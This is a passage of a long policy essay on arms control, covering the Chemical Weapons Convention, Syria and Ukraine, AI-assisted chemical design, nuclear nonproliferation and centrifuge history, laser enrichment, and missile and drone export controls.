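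Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also restrict trade with countries outside it. They may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals will be used for peaceful purposes. These rules gave countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

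In return, Article XI promises members free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes and requires them to review their trade rules to match. Australia told the Geneva negotiators in August 1992 that the Australia Group's members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied, but the members kept the controls. The group argues that the Convention itself forbids helping anyone acquire chemical weapons and that governments meet this obligation through licensing. Iran and others see the controls as a second, private set of rules imposed on members in good standing, an objection also raised in the dispute over Article X of the biological treaty. The exporters' legal case is reasonable, but their 1992 statement had led buyers to expect looser controls.

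### Why chemical companies agreed

Chemical companies had several reasons to support the treaty. Iraq's purchases had embarrassed them, and they did not want customers to associate their products with poison gas. They also preferred one set of international rules to a growing number of national export controls. Companies helped design the system that would regulate them by meeting with government representatives in Canberra in September 1989 and opening plants for trial inspections.

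American companies had a further reason to support the treaty once it was about to take effect, because its trade restrictions would apply to them if the Senate refused to ratify. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that the restrictions could cost up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate ratified the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

The Convention protects companies' secrets in several ways. Its confidentiality annex requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and to collect only the information they need. Agreements for particular plants can specify in advance which areas inspectors will see. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains chemicals on the schedules, so they do not learn a company's formula. In 1998, Congress added further protections by barring inspectors from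 sending samples out of the United States and letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The power to refuse is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which allows no refusals.

Biotechnology companies rejected similar inspections in 2001. Attitude explains only part of the difference between the two industries. A chemical company's secret is often how it runs a large process cheaply, which is harder for an inspector to steal than a microbial strain.

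### Stockpiles and holdouts

Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them held by Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Inspectors monitored the destruction throughout. Both countries had nuclear weapons and large chemical arsenals and could have stayed outside the convention, but they joined and destroyed their declared stocks. There is no similar certainty that the Soviet Union gave up its biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention.

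Japan still has to clear weapons that its army abandoned in China. By 31 January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or about 86%.

The Convention had 193 members in 2024, according to an OPCW paper reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed, and Israel had signed without ratifying.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after its government killed hundreds of people in a sarin attack near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Syrian forces continued to use gas, including chlorine, which is widely used to treat water and is not listed in the convention's schedules. In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air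 force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

OPCW inspectors detected Syria's cheating but had no means of ending it. Staff had doubted the country's declaration since 2014 and listed 26 unresolved issues, but could not settle most of them while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites. Members suspended Syria's voting and other rights in April 2021, as The Trench's *OPCW* records, but Syria still did not provide a full declaration.

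After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let the OPCW in. By March 2026, only seven of the 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration had been settled. OPCW staff had visited 20 sites, and more than 100 might still need a visit. Even a cooperative government may not control its own depots. At a base near Aleppo, staff expected to find 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons, and they had asked the Syrians to leave them in place. When they arrived in January, they learned that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

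### Ukraine and the limits of blame

Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. OPCW experts have made three visits and found the tear gas CS in several battlefield samples, but their findings do not identify who used it.

Britain argues that the OPCW already has the authority to name the perpetrators, but the director-general disagrees. Members gave his staff that authority for Syria in 2018, and he says they would have to decide again for any other country. The same limit applies to reports of gas in Sudan's civil war. The director-general also warned in March that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent his staff from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026.

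### New chemicals and AI

The purpose-based ban has worked well for new poisons. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, but the director-general confirmed that using any toxic chemical to kill counts as using a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Members can also update the schedules, as they did in 2020 for the Novichok nerve agents after the poisonings in Salisbury, England.

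The same legal reasoning covers a poison that someone designs with AI, but finding it is harder because routine inspections are based on lists of chemicals and tonnages. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a group of experts that advised the organization throughout 2025, examines the problem. The report still awaited formal adoption in March. It describes how chemists once needed years of tacit knowledge to fix failed reactions and increase production. Software can now suggest a route to a chemical, the ingredients and the reaction conditions. The report cites a well-known demonstration in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model and got tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Turning such a molecule into a stable weapon would still take much more work.

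The experts worry more about combining such software with laboratories that carry out customers' instructions remotely. RAND researchers had identified fifteen organizations that run them. A customer could in principle have a chemical made without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment, so export licences and purchase records would cover only part of this activity. The experts suggest that providers check who their customers are and screen requests for dangerous chemicals. They also want the OPCW to use similar software to search for new ways to make known agents, especially ones that avoid the listed chemicals. The results would help inspectors, but the OPCW would have to keep them secret because they would also show how to get around the schedules.

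Customer checks can work when a company runs the software or the laboratory itself, but they can do little about open-source tools for planning chemical synthesis, which anyone can already install on their own computer.

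## Nuclear weapons and the spread of the gas centrifuge

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and for the first decades of the nuclear age only a huge industrial effort could produce either. This gave governments a chokepoint that they lacked with chemical or biological weapons, which helps explain why Lederberg thought nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, had favored the great powers. In 1968 governments built the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty around this chokepoint. By then American officials already knew about the gas centrifuge, which would make it easier to enrich uranium without such a large industrial effort.

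Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and much higher for a weapon. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Both kinds of plant can supply power stations or weapons.

### The plans of 1946

Early in 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a group of advisers how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The group rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Peaceful and military programs share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge intentions, and every country with a large program would own plants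 that it could use to make weapons.

The advisers proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could keep safer equipment, such as research reactors. Any national enrichment plant would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

The plan assumed that an authority could acquire most of the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, had tried to corner the supply for the United States and Britain, and expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took only four. Uranium ore turned out to be fairly common, while the industry needed to enrich it or turn it into plutonium was scarce.

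Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its program while the Americans still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go further without Soviet consent.

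Congress had meanwhile passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain. The nuclear policy analyst Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. It lasted until 1954, when the United States began to sell reactors to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would check that they did.

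### The bargain of 1968

Selling reactors made American officials nervous from the start. One lamented in 1955 that many countries could come to produce large quantities of material equally useful for power and for bombs. The CIA wrote in 1957 that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to begin a weapons program. In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programs would be the closest to a bomb.

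Since 1958, Ireland had been asking the UN General Assembly for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over their weapons, or the information needed to make them, and other states would not acquire them. The resolution was easy to vote for because it was not binding. Negotiators then spent years arguing about whether the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with its allies, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to them.

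The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

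Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, covering all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. Exporters may supply such material, and the specialized equipment for making it, to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. The nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept safeguards.

In return, the non-nuclear states got Articles IV and VI. Article IV, the peaceful-use clause, recognizes an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. It neither mentions nor excludes enrichment. A member can therefore build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn to run it, and then leave the treaty with three months' notice under Article X. This option mattered less when hardly any state could afford such a plant. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward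 disarmament and an end to the nuclear arms race, but sets no deadline.

India refused to sign. Its delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, argued that it was unrealistic to ask countries to give up the bomb forever while the existing nuclear powers kept and enlarged their arsenals. India wanted a treaty that restrained both groups, and objected that this one permanently divided states into two classes according to whether they had exploded a nuclear device before an arbitrary date. The date mattered particularly to India because China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough for the treaty to recognize it as a nuclear power.

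India's description of the treaty was accurate, and became more so in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Most non-nuclear states joined anyway because they had no plans to build a bomb and the treaty also restrained their neighbors. A country whose main rival was already allowed to have nuclear weapons gained much less from it. India tested a device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

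### Why West Germany accepted inspectors

In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. West Germany had an advanced nuclear industry, and its American and British competitors would face no inspections. President Johnson tried to answer this complaint that December by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too.

The Germans worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets. In private talks with the Americans, they did not claim that inspectors would learn anything about West Germany's other military forces, and inspectors in a nuclear plant would see little of them. The officials also thought inspections would help them by showing the Soviet Union that they weren't secretly building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and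 ratified it in 1975. Biotechnology companies also feared for their secrets when diplomats proposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, but no government stood to gain as much from reassuring a nervous superpower.

Inspectors mostly do bookkeeping. The uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount leaving in the product and waste, so inspectors measure stocks, check shipments and look for discrepancies. They can measure only a sample, and always with some error, so the method gives statistical confidence rather than proof. Safeguards can't stop anyone from taking material. They are supposed to deter governments by exposing them early, which is why, Acton reports, people often compare safeguards to a burglar alarm.

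The fear that civilian nuclear programs would lead to bombs has mostly not come true. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that such programs make a bomb technically easier to build, but also attract more scrutiny and give a government more to lose from sanctions. India's nuclear test showed that the fear had some basis. Afterward, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. The Australia Group later did the same for chemicals.

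### A cheaper way to enrich uranium

The United States enriched most of its uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a lot of power. It had considered centrifuges during the Second World War but gave up on them because they kept breaking down. Soviet scientists working with German and Austrian prisoners solved the problem. American intelligence learned of this after one of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, returned to the West. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, hired him to repeat his work in Virginia.

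The AEC then asked a contractor, Union Carbide, how the centrifuge would affect proliferation. According to the National Security Archive (2012), which published the declassified papers, Union Carbide's 1960 study concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant able to supply a few weapons. Such a plant would fit into a modest-sized building and run on about four megawatts, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or thousands. This comparison overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because it sets a small plant against very large ones. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* puts the saving in electricity at more than 90%. The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper and removed the need for the large power supply and large building that had made a diffusion plant hard to hide.

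Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need, and revised the figures in 1964:

| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

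By these estimates, keeping American results secret would delay a country with some industry by two or three years. Only the poorest countries depended entirely on outsiders.

American secrecy would achieve nothing if other countries published their research, and the West Germans and Dutch were doing theirs in the open. They wanted to make reactor fuel without relying on American supplies. Brazil had already bought a few centrifuges. An Atomic Energy Commission official estimated in 1960 that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the technology, and the commission's director of classification worried that China might one day buy centrifuges on the open market.

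The AEC wanted the Europeans to classify their work. The State Department expected the West Germans to hesitate, because their neighbors might take sudden secrecy as a sign that West Germany was making a bomb. Nonetheless, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed later that year to keep new centrifuge research secret. The three countries eventually pooled their programs, and in 1971 their industrial partners founded Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations.

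### The Khan network

A secret that many engineers need for their daily work is hard to keep. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge project from 1972. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and, at least as usefully, knowledge of which companies sold the parts. Pakistan bought equipment from many of those suppliers and built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies made what the National Security Archive calls a "half-hearted" effort to stop it, because they had other priorities in the Cold War. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

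Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran from 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya tried to buy an entire program, from centrifuges to a weapon design. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up the program two months later. Much of the equipment went to Oak Ridge, the American nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, and a photograph in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* shows President George W. Bush viewing it there. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

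Governments had designed export controls on the assumption that the dangerous sellers were a few rich countries, which could agree on rules among themselves. Pakistan wasn't bound by those rules. Khan's network sold from one developing country to another through middlemen in places such as Dubai, and had parts made in ordinary workshops.

### Wider inspections

Iraq exposed a different weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had been running a large secret enrichment program while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material and found nothing wrong. The IAEA had followed its rules, which required it to count the material that Iraq declared.

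On 15 May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must report on everything from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of uranium. More than 140 countries now apply the protocol.

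The swabs were useful in Iran, whose secret plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there, which contradicted Iran's claim to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. But the inspectors already knew about the site when they sampled it. Iran never ratified the protocol and stopped applying it in 2021, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. A wider inspection system works best in countries that agree to it, and most of those countries do not worry other governments.

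### Kemp's case against supply controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that governments are wrong to rely on export controls to stop the spread of centrifuges, because almost any state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled parts. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, studied the history of centrifuge programs in about twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. Such a machine required the best engineering available in the 1950s, but ordinary manufacturing caught up during the 1970s and 1980s.

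*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. That is a small fraction of the CIA's 1963 estimate of the cost of a minimal bomb program, even before adjusting for inflation.

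If so many countries can do this, something other than technology must explain why only nine have nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most governments value their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than they would value a bomb, especially when nobody threatens them, and that they believe responsible countries do without one. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges on their own, and most of them did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp wants governments to spend less effort on blocking technology and more on addressing the fears and ambitions that make states want the bomb.

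The argument is strongest against the view that export controls can prevent proliferation indefinitely. More careful defenders of export controls claim only that they delay proliferation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the delay would be and whether governments would use it.

Cost is one point of dispute. Acton estimated in 2016 that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. That is more than ten times Kemp's estimate, but Kemp's covers only a small plant built by someone who already knows how, while Acton's includes the whole effort of learning to build one. A government starting from nothing would spend closer to Acton's figure, though most states could afford either.

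The record of actual proliferators supports Kemp's argument less well than his list of countries suggests. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all used designs that came from Urenco. They may have been able to build centrifuges without them, as Kemp's argument implies, but they evidently thought the designs worth having. Iran bought its first centrifuge technology in 1987 and announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium. Controls account for some of those nineteen years, along with bad management, diplomacy and perhaps a lack of urgency. Kemp accepts that some governments struggle to run a research program. He says Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for this reason, and that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

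By a common scholarly count, seven countries began a serious bomb project before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. This counts against the expectation that cheaper technology produces bombs faster. The pattern fits both the claim that controls and inspections slowed the later projects and Kemp's view that management was the hard part, since dictators ran many of those projects badly. The count can't separate these explanations, because controls tightened at about the same time that different kinds of countries began trying to build bombs.

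Export controls can help expose a weapons program even when they don't stop it. A government that has to buy parts through front companies leaves a trail that intelligence agencies can follow, as they did with the ship bound for Libya. That trail disappears if the government makes everything at home, as Kemp thinks it can. Political restraint can also result from foreign pressure. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons work largely under pressure from the United States, which could apply it partly because it knew what they were trying to buy or build.

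CISSM (2023), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, concluded that denying technology has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states, and has encouraged some to develop their own. The nuclear record supports that judgment better than either faith in controls or Kemp's dismissal of them. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, noted that American nuclear experts have disagreed about the value of such controls since 1945, and doubted that Kemp's article would settle the matter.

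### Laser enrichment

A possible successor to the centrifuge uses lasers to separate the two forms of uranium. General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian version, called Silex, in 2006 and applied in 2009 for an American licence to build a commercial plant. Critics worried that the design might be stolen, and that if an American company proved laser enrichment was profitable, other countries would know it was worth developing.

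In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS) petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require every company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to include an assessment of the proliferation risk in its application. APS argued that the existing procedure scattered the relevant questions across the application and never put them together. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in support, according to the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013).

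The commission licensed the plant on 25 September 2012 and refused the petition the following year. In *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the NRC argued that a private company can't judge what foreign governments will do because it has no access to intelligence. It also argued that nonproliferation policy belongs to the president, Congress and the State Department, and that its own rules already protect plants against theft and leaks. The State Department had also assessed Silex in 1999, before Australia transferred it to the United States.

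The point about intelligence is a good one, and the company's unpublished assessment does not inspire confidence. Acton reports that it was said to be seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. But these are reasons for the government to do the work. The 1999 assessment was meant to show that the agreement with Australia protected the technology and that the United States would not put it to military use. It did not have to cover whether a successful American plant would encourage imitators. Acton told The National Interest, in *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, that he wasn't necessarily against the technology, but that it was "crazy" to commercialize it before anyone had done a full analysis.

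Because uranium prices were low, nobody built the plant, and the licence ended on 5 January 2021. Global Laser Enrichment, which now belongs to the Australian developer Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco, tested the process on a large scale in 2025. That June it applied for a new licence, this time for a site in Paducah, Kentucky.

It is uncertain how much lasers would add to the danger. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites an estimate that a laser plant making enough uranium for at least one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court, and contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which cover tens of thousands of square meters. A secret centrifuge plant is a fairer comparison, and Kemp says one already fits in a school cafeteria. Lasers would also use only modestly less electricity than centrifuges. They pose a more distinctive problem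 for export controls, because factories and hospitals also use powerful lasers, and for inspectors, because the IAEA designed its methods for centrifuges. NTI also points out that laser enrichment requires rare expertise and lasers that are hard to get. A state that wanted a bomb soon would probably still choose centrifuges, whose design has circulated for fifty years.

The NRC granted the new licence on 30 November 2026, two months ahead of schedule, according to *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026), from the Kentucky radio station WKMS. Residents and an environmental group had sued unsuccessfully to stop the process, mainly over its environmental review. The $1.76 billion plant would first process depleted uranium left over from the old diffusion plant next door. The licence limits enrichment to 8%, far below what a bomb needs,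 but it doesn't restrict what others might learn from the company's success.

CSIS's *SILEX*, written after the 2025 test, still called for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risks, fifteen years after the physicists' petition. The company hopes to start production by the end of 2030, but according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*, it has not yet made a final investment decision.

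## Missiles and drones

On 16 April 1987, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which they would restrict exports of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Like the Australia Group, it is a supply-side control with shared guidelines and a shared list of equipment but no treaty. It has no inspections and no agreed penalty for breaking the rules. Unlike the American proposal of 1964 to freeze the superpowers' missiles, it did not limit the members' own missiles.

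A country with a nuclear bomb still needs a way to deliver it, and by 1980 several more countries seemed to be developing missiles or rockets that could do so. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched its own space rocket in 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) recounts that in November 1982 President Reagan ordered officials to find ways of controlling such technology. They talked first to Britain and then to the five other governments they considered major suppliers, but did not invite the Soviet Union.

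The official reason was nuclear proliferation, but the White House also had commerce in mind. It pointed out in its announcement (Reagan Library, 1987) that a common list would keep any of the seven from gaining or losing business. An exporter is more willing to give up a sale if its competitors have to give it up too, and a common list can ensure that only while those competitors are part of the arrangement.

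### The threshold

The strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, as well as their main parts, such as engines and guidance sets. The guidelines, reprinted in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), set a "strong presumption to deny" such exports and rule out selling the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials and, under a later addition, missiles and drones with the same range but a smaller payload. Governments decide those exports case by case. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that missiles and drones below both categories fall outside the MTCR's controls.

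Canada explained that the members chose 500 kilograms because a new nuclear power's first bombs would probably be crude and heavy, and 300 kilometres because that matched the distance between likely enemies in most regions. The members were therefore regulating missiles that could carry a first-generation nuclear warhead to a neighbor's cities. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter, so in January 1993 the members added a presumption against exporting any missile, whatever its size, if they judged that the buyer intended it for weapons of mass destruction.

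A seller can also seek an exemption by choosing which range and payload to state. In 1991 China argued that its M-11 missile was exempt because it carried 800 kilograms only about 290 kilometres. The Americans replied that it would fly farther with a lighter warhead. MTCR members had never defined "range" or "payload", and they discussed the problem at a meeting in Warsaw in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*.

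The guidelines exclude piloted aircraft, although an F-16 fighter can carry a heavier payload farther than many of the missiles they cover. The founding members sold such aircraft and would probably not have agreed to stop. China, which had promised Washington in February 1992 to follow the guidelines, threatened that September to withdraw the promise because the United States was selling F-16s to Taiwan.

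### The objection about space launchers

The guidelines state that they are not meant to impede national space programs "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems." This condition removes most of the assurance, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead to another continent. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, describes the vast majority of launcher technology as interchangeable with ballistic missile technology. Category I explicitly includes space launchers, and the MTCR's current *Guidelines for transfer* call for restraint in transferring such items "regardless of their purpose".

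In March 1988 Brazil's air force announced that restrictions on parts would prevent it from building its VLS satellite launcher before 1992. The following year France considered selling Brazil the technology of its Viking rocket engine. The United States objected that Brazil had a history of turning civilian rockets into military ones. A Brazilian embassy spokesman answered that the engine was for a peaceful space industry, "which we think we have a right to do." France at first seemed ready to give up the sale, but reconsidered when China approached Brazil.

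In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on the Indian Space Research Organization and the Russian agency Glavkosmos over a contract for cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel. U. R. Rao, the head of the Indian agency, called the MTCR "blatantly discriminatory". Russia and India proposed an international inspection to show that the deal was peaceful, but the United States did not take up the offer and sent its own team to Russia.

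India argued, on good technical grounds, that a cryogenic engine makes a poor weapon because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch. But the American suspicion also had some basis. India's Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used the first stage of the space rocket that had worried Washington in 1980, and the engineer A. P. J. Kalam had led work on both. A general rule about launchers was bound to restrict some harmless engines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promises access to civilian technology under inspection, but the members offered countries like India no similar route.

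Rao predicted that sanctions might help India by strengthening its resolve. Russia eventually supplied finished engines without the know-how to build them, and India successfully flew its own engine in January 2014, more than twenty years after the sanctions. The controls therefore delayed India considerably but did not stop it. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 but still never got the VLS into orbit, which suggests that foreign restrictions were not its only problem.

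India joined in 2016. In January 2025 President Biden partly addressed the old complaint, but only for selected countries. *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (White House, 2025) describes a memorandum of 3 January that loosened American policy. Officials would now consider launcher exports to vetted partners' space programs case by case, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. An Indian source told the *Deccan Herald*, in *Biden updates US export control to clear way for commercial space cooperation*, that the change would help India and the United States work together in space. A country's access to a launcher therefore depends partly on its relations with Washington, which was much of what Rao had objected to.

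### What the controls did for missiles

In the first 29 months of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the United States refused 29 export licences and the other members reported refusing 13. Ozga credits the MTCR with helping to end Argentina's Condor II missile and two Brazilian missile programs, and with delaying India's. Export controls made the Condor harder to build, because an Italian company stopped supplying it after Washington blocked American technology sales to the company. But they were not the only reason the program ended. Argentina's new government was also short of money and wanted better relations with the United States.

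North Korea was outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and sold missiles to Iran and Syria. The United States sanctioned the same two North Korean companies twice in 1992, with little effect. Ozga concludes that the MTCR could slow the spread of missile technology but not, by itself, prevent a country from building missiles.

Working without a treaty had advantages. The seven founders could begin without waiting for everyone else, and the group has since grown to 35 countries. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who worked on the MTCR for many years, argues in a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that future agreements are more likely to be informal coalitions like this one than treaties. But any member can reinterpret an informal rule without leaving the group, and the United States later did so.

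### Drones under the threshold

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) put drones in the same category as cruise missiles in 1987, when almost all useful drones belonged to armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, date the shift toward civilian use to 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. Farmers, builders and film crews began buying drones, the machines got cheaper and better, and civilian models became harder to tell from military ones. By 2012 the MTCR covered only 7% of drone systems.

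The table compares four drones used in recent wars. Payloads and ranges are approximate. Prices are rough estimates from press reports and analysts, since they vary with what is sold with the aircraft.

| Drone | Payload | Range | Price | MTCR category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American MQ-9 Reaper | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | $30 million | I |
| Turkish Bayraktar TB2 | 150 kg | Over 300 km | $5 million | II |
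| Iranian Shahed-136 | 50 kg | Up to 2,000 km | $20,000–50,000 | II |
| Small racing-type drone with explosives | 1–3 kg | 10–20 km | About $500 | None |

The price of a Shahed is uncertain. Leaked documents suggest that Russia agreed to pay Iran about $193,000 each for 6,000 of them, in a deal that included help building a factory. Once the factory was running, Russia could make them for much less. The lower estimates are plausible because the American military puts the cost of LUCAS, its copy of the design, at about $35,000. At that price, the cost of one Reaper would buy more than 800. A Patriot air defence interceptor costs about $4 million.

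Azerbaijan used TB2s to destroy Armenian tanks and air defences in 2020, and Ukraine used them against Russian columns in 2022. Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025 by the Ukrainian air force's count, many of them decoys. Both armies also use enormous numbers of small drones at the front. Ukraine's government says its manufacturers made more than two million drones in 2024. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, Royal United Services Institute, 2025) estimates that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment. It also reports that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones missed their targets, a failure rate that an army can afford when each drone costs $500.

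Russia and Ukraine are both members of the MTCR. The guidelines restrict what they sell, not what they build or fire.

A threshold based on range and payload misses these weapons because neither number measures what makes them dangerous. Payload mattered in 1987 because a crude nuclear bomb is heavy and has to be delivered whole, but an attacker can split conventional explosives among several drones. Ten Shaheds, which together cost perhaps $350,000, carry as much as one missile at the Category I limit, and each can hit a different transformer or fuel tank. A small drone with a camera needs only a kilogram or two of explosive, because its pilot can steer it into an open hatch.

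Range limits have also become easier to work around. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 small drones that its agents had hidden in trucks and driven close to the airfields. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, although the drones' own range would have been far below the 300-kilometre limit.

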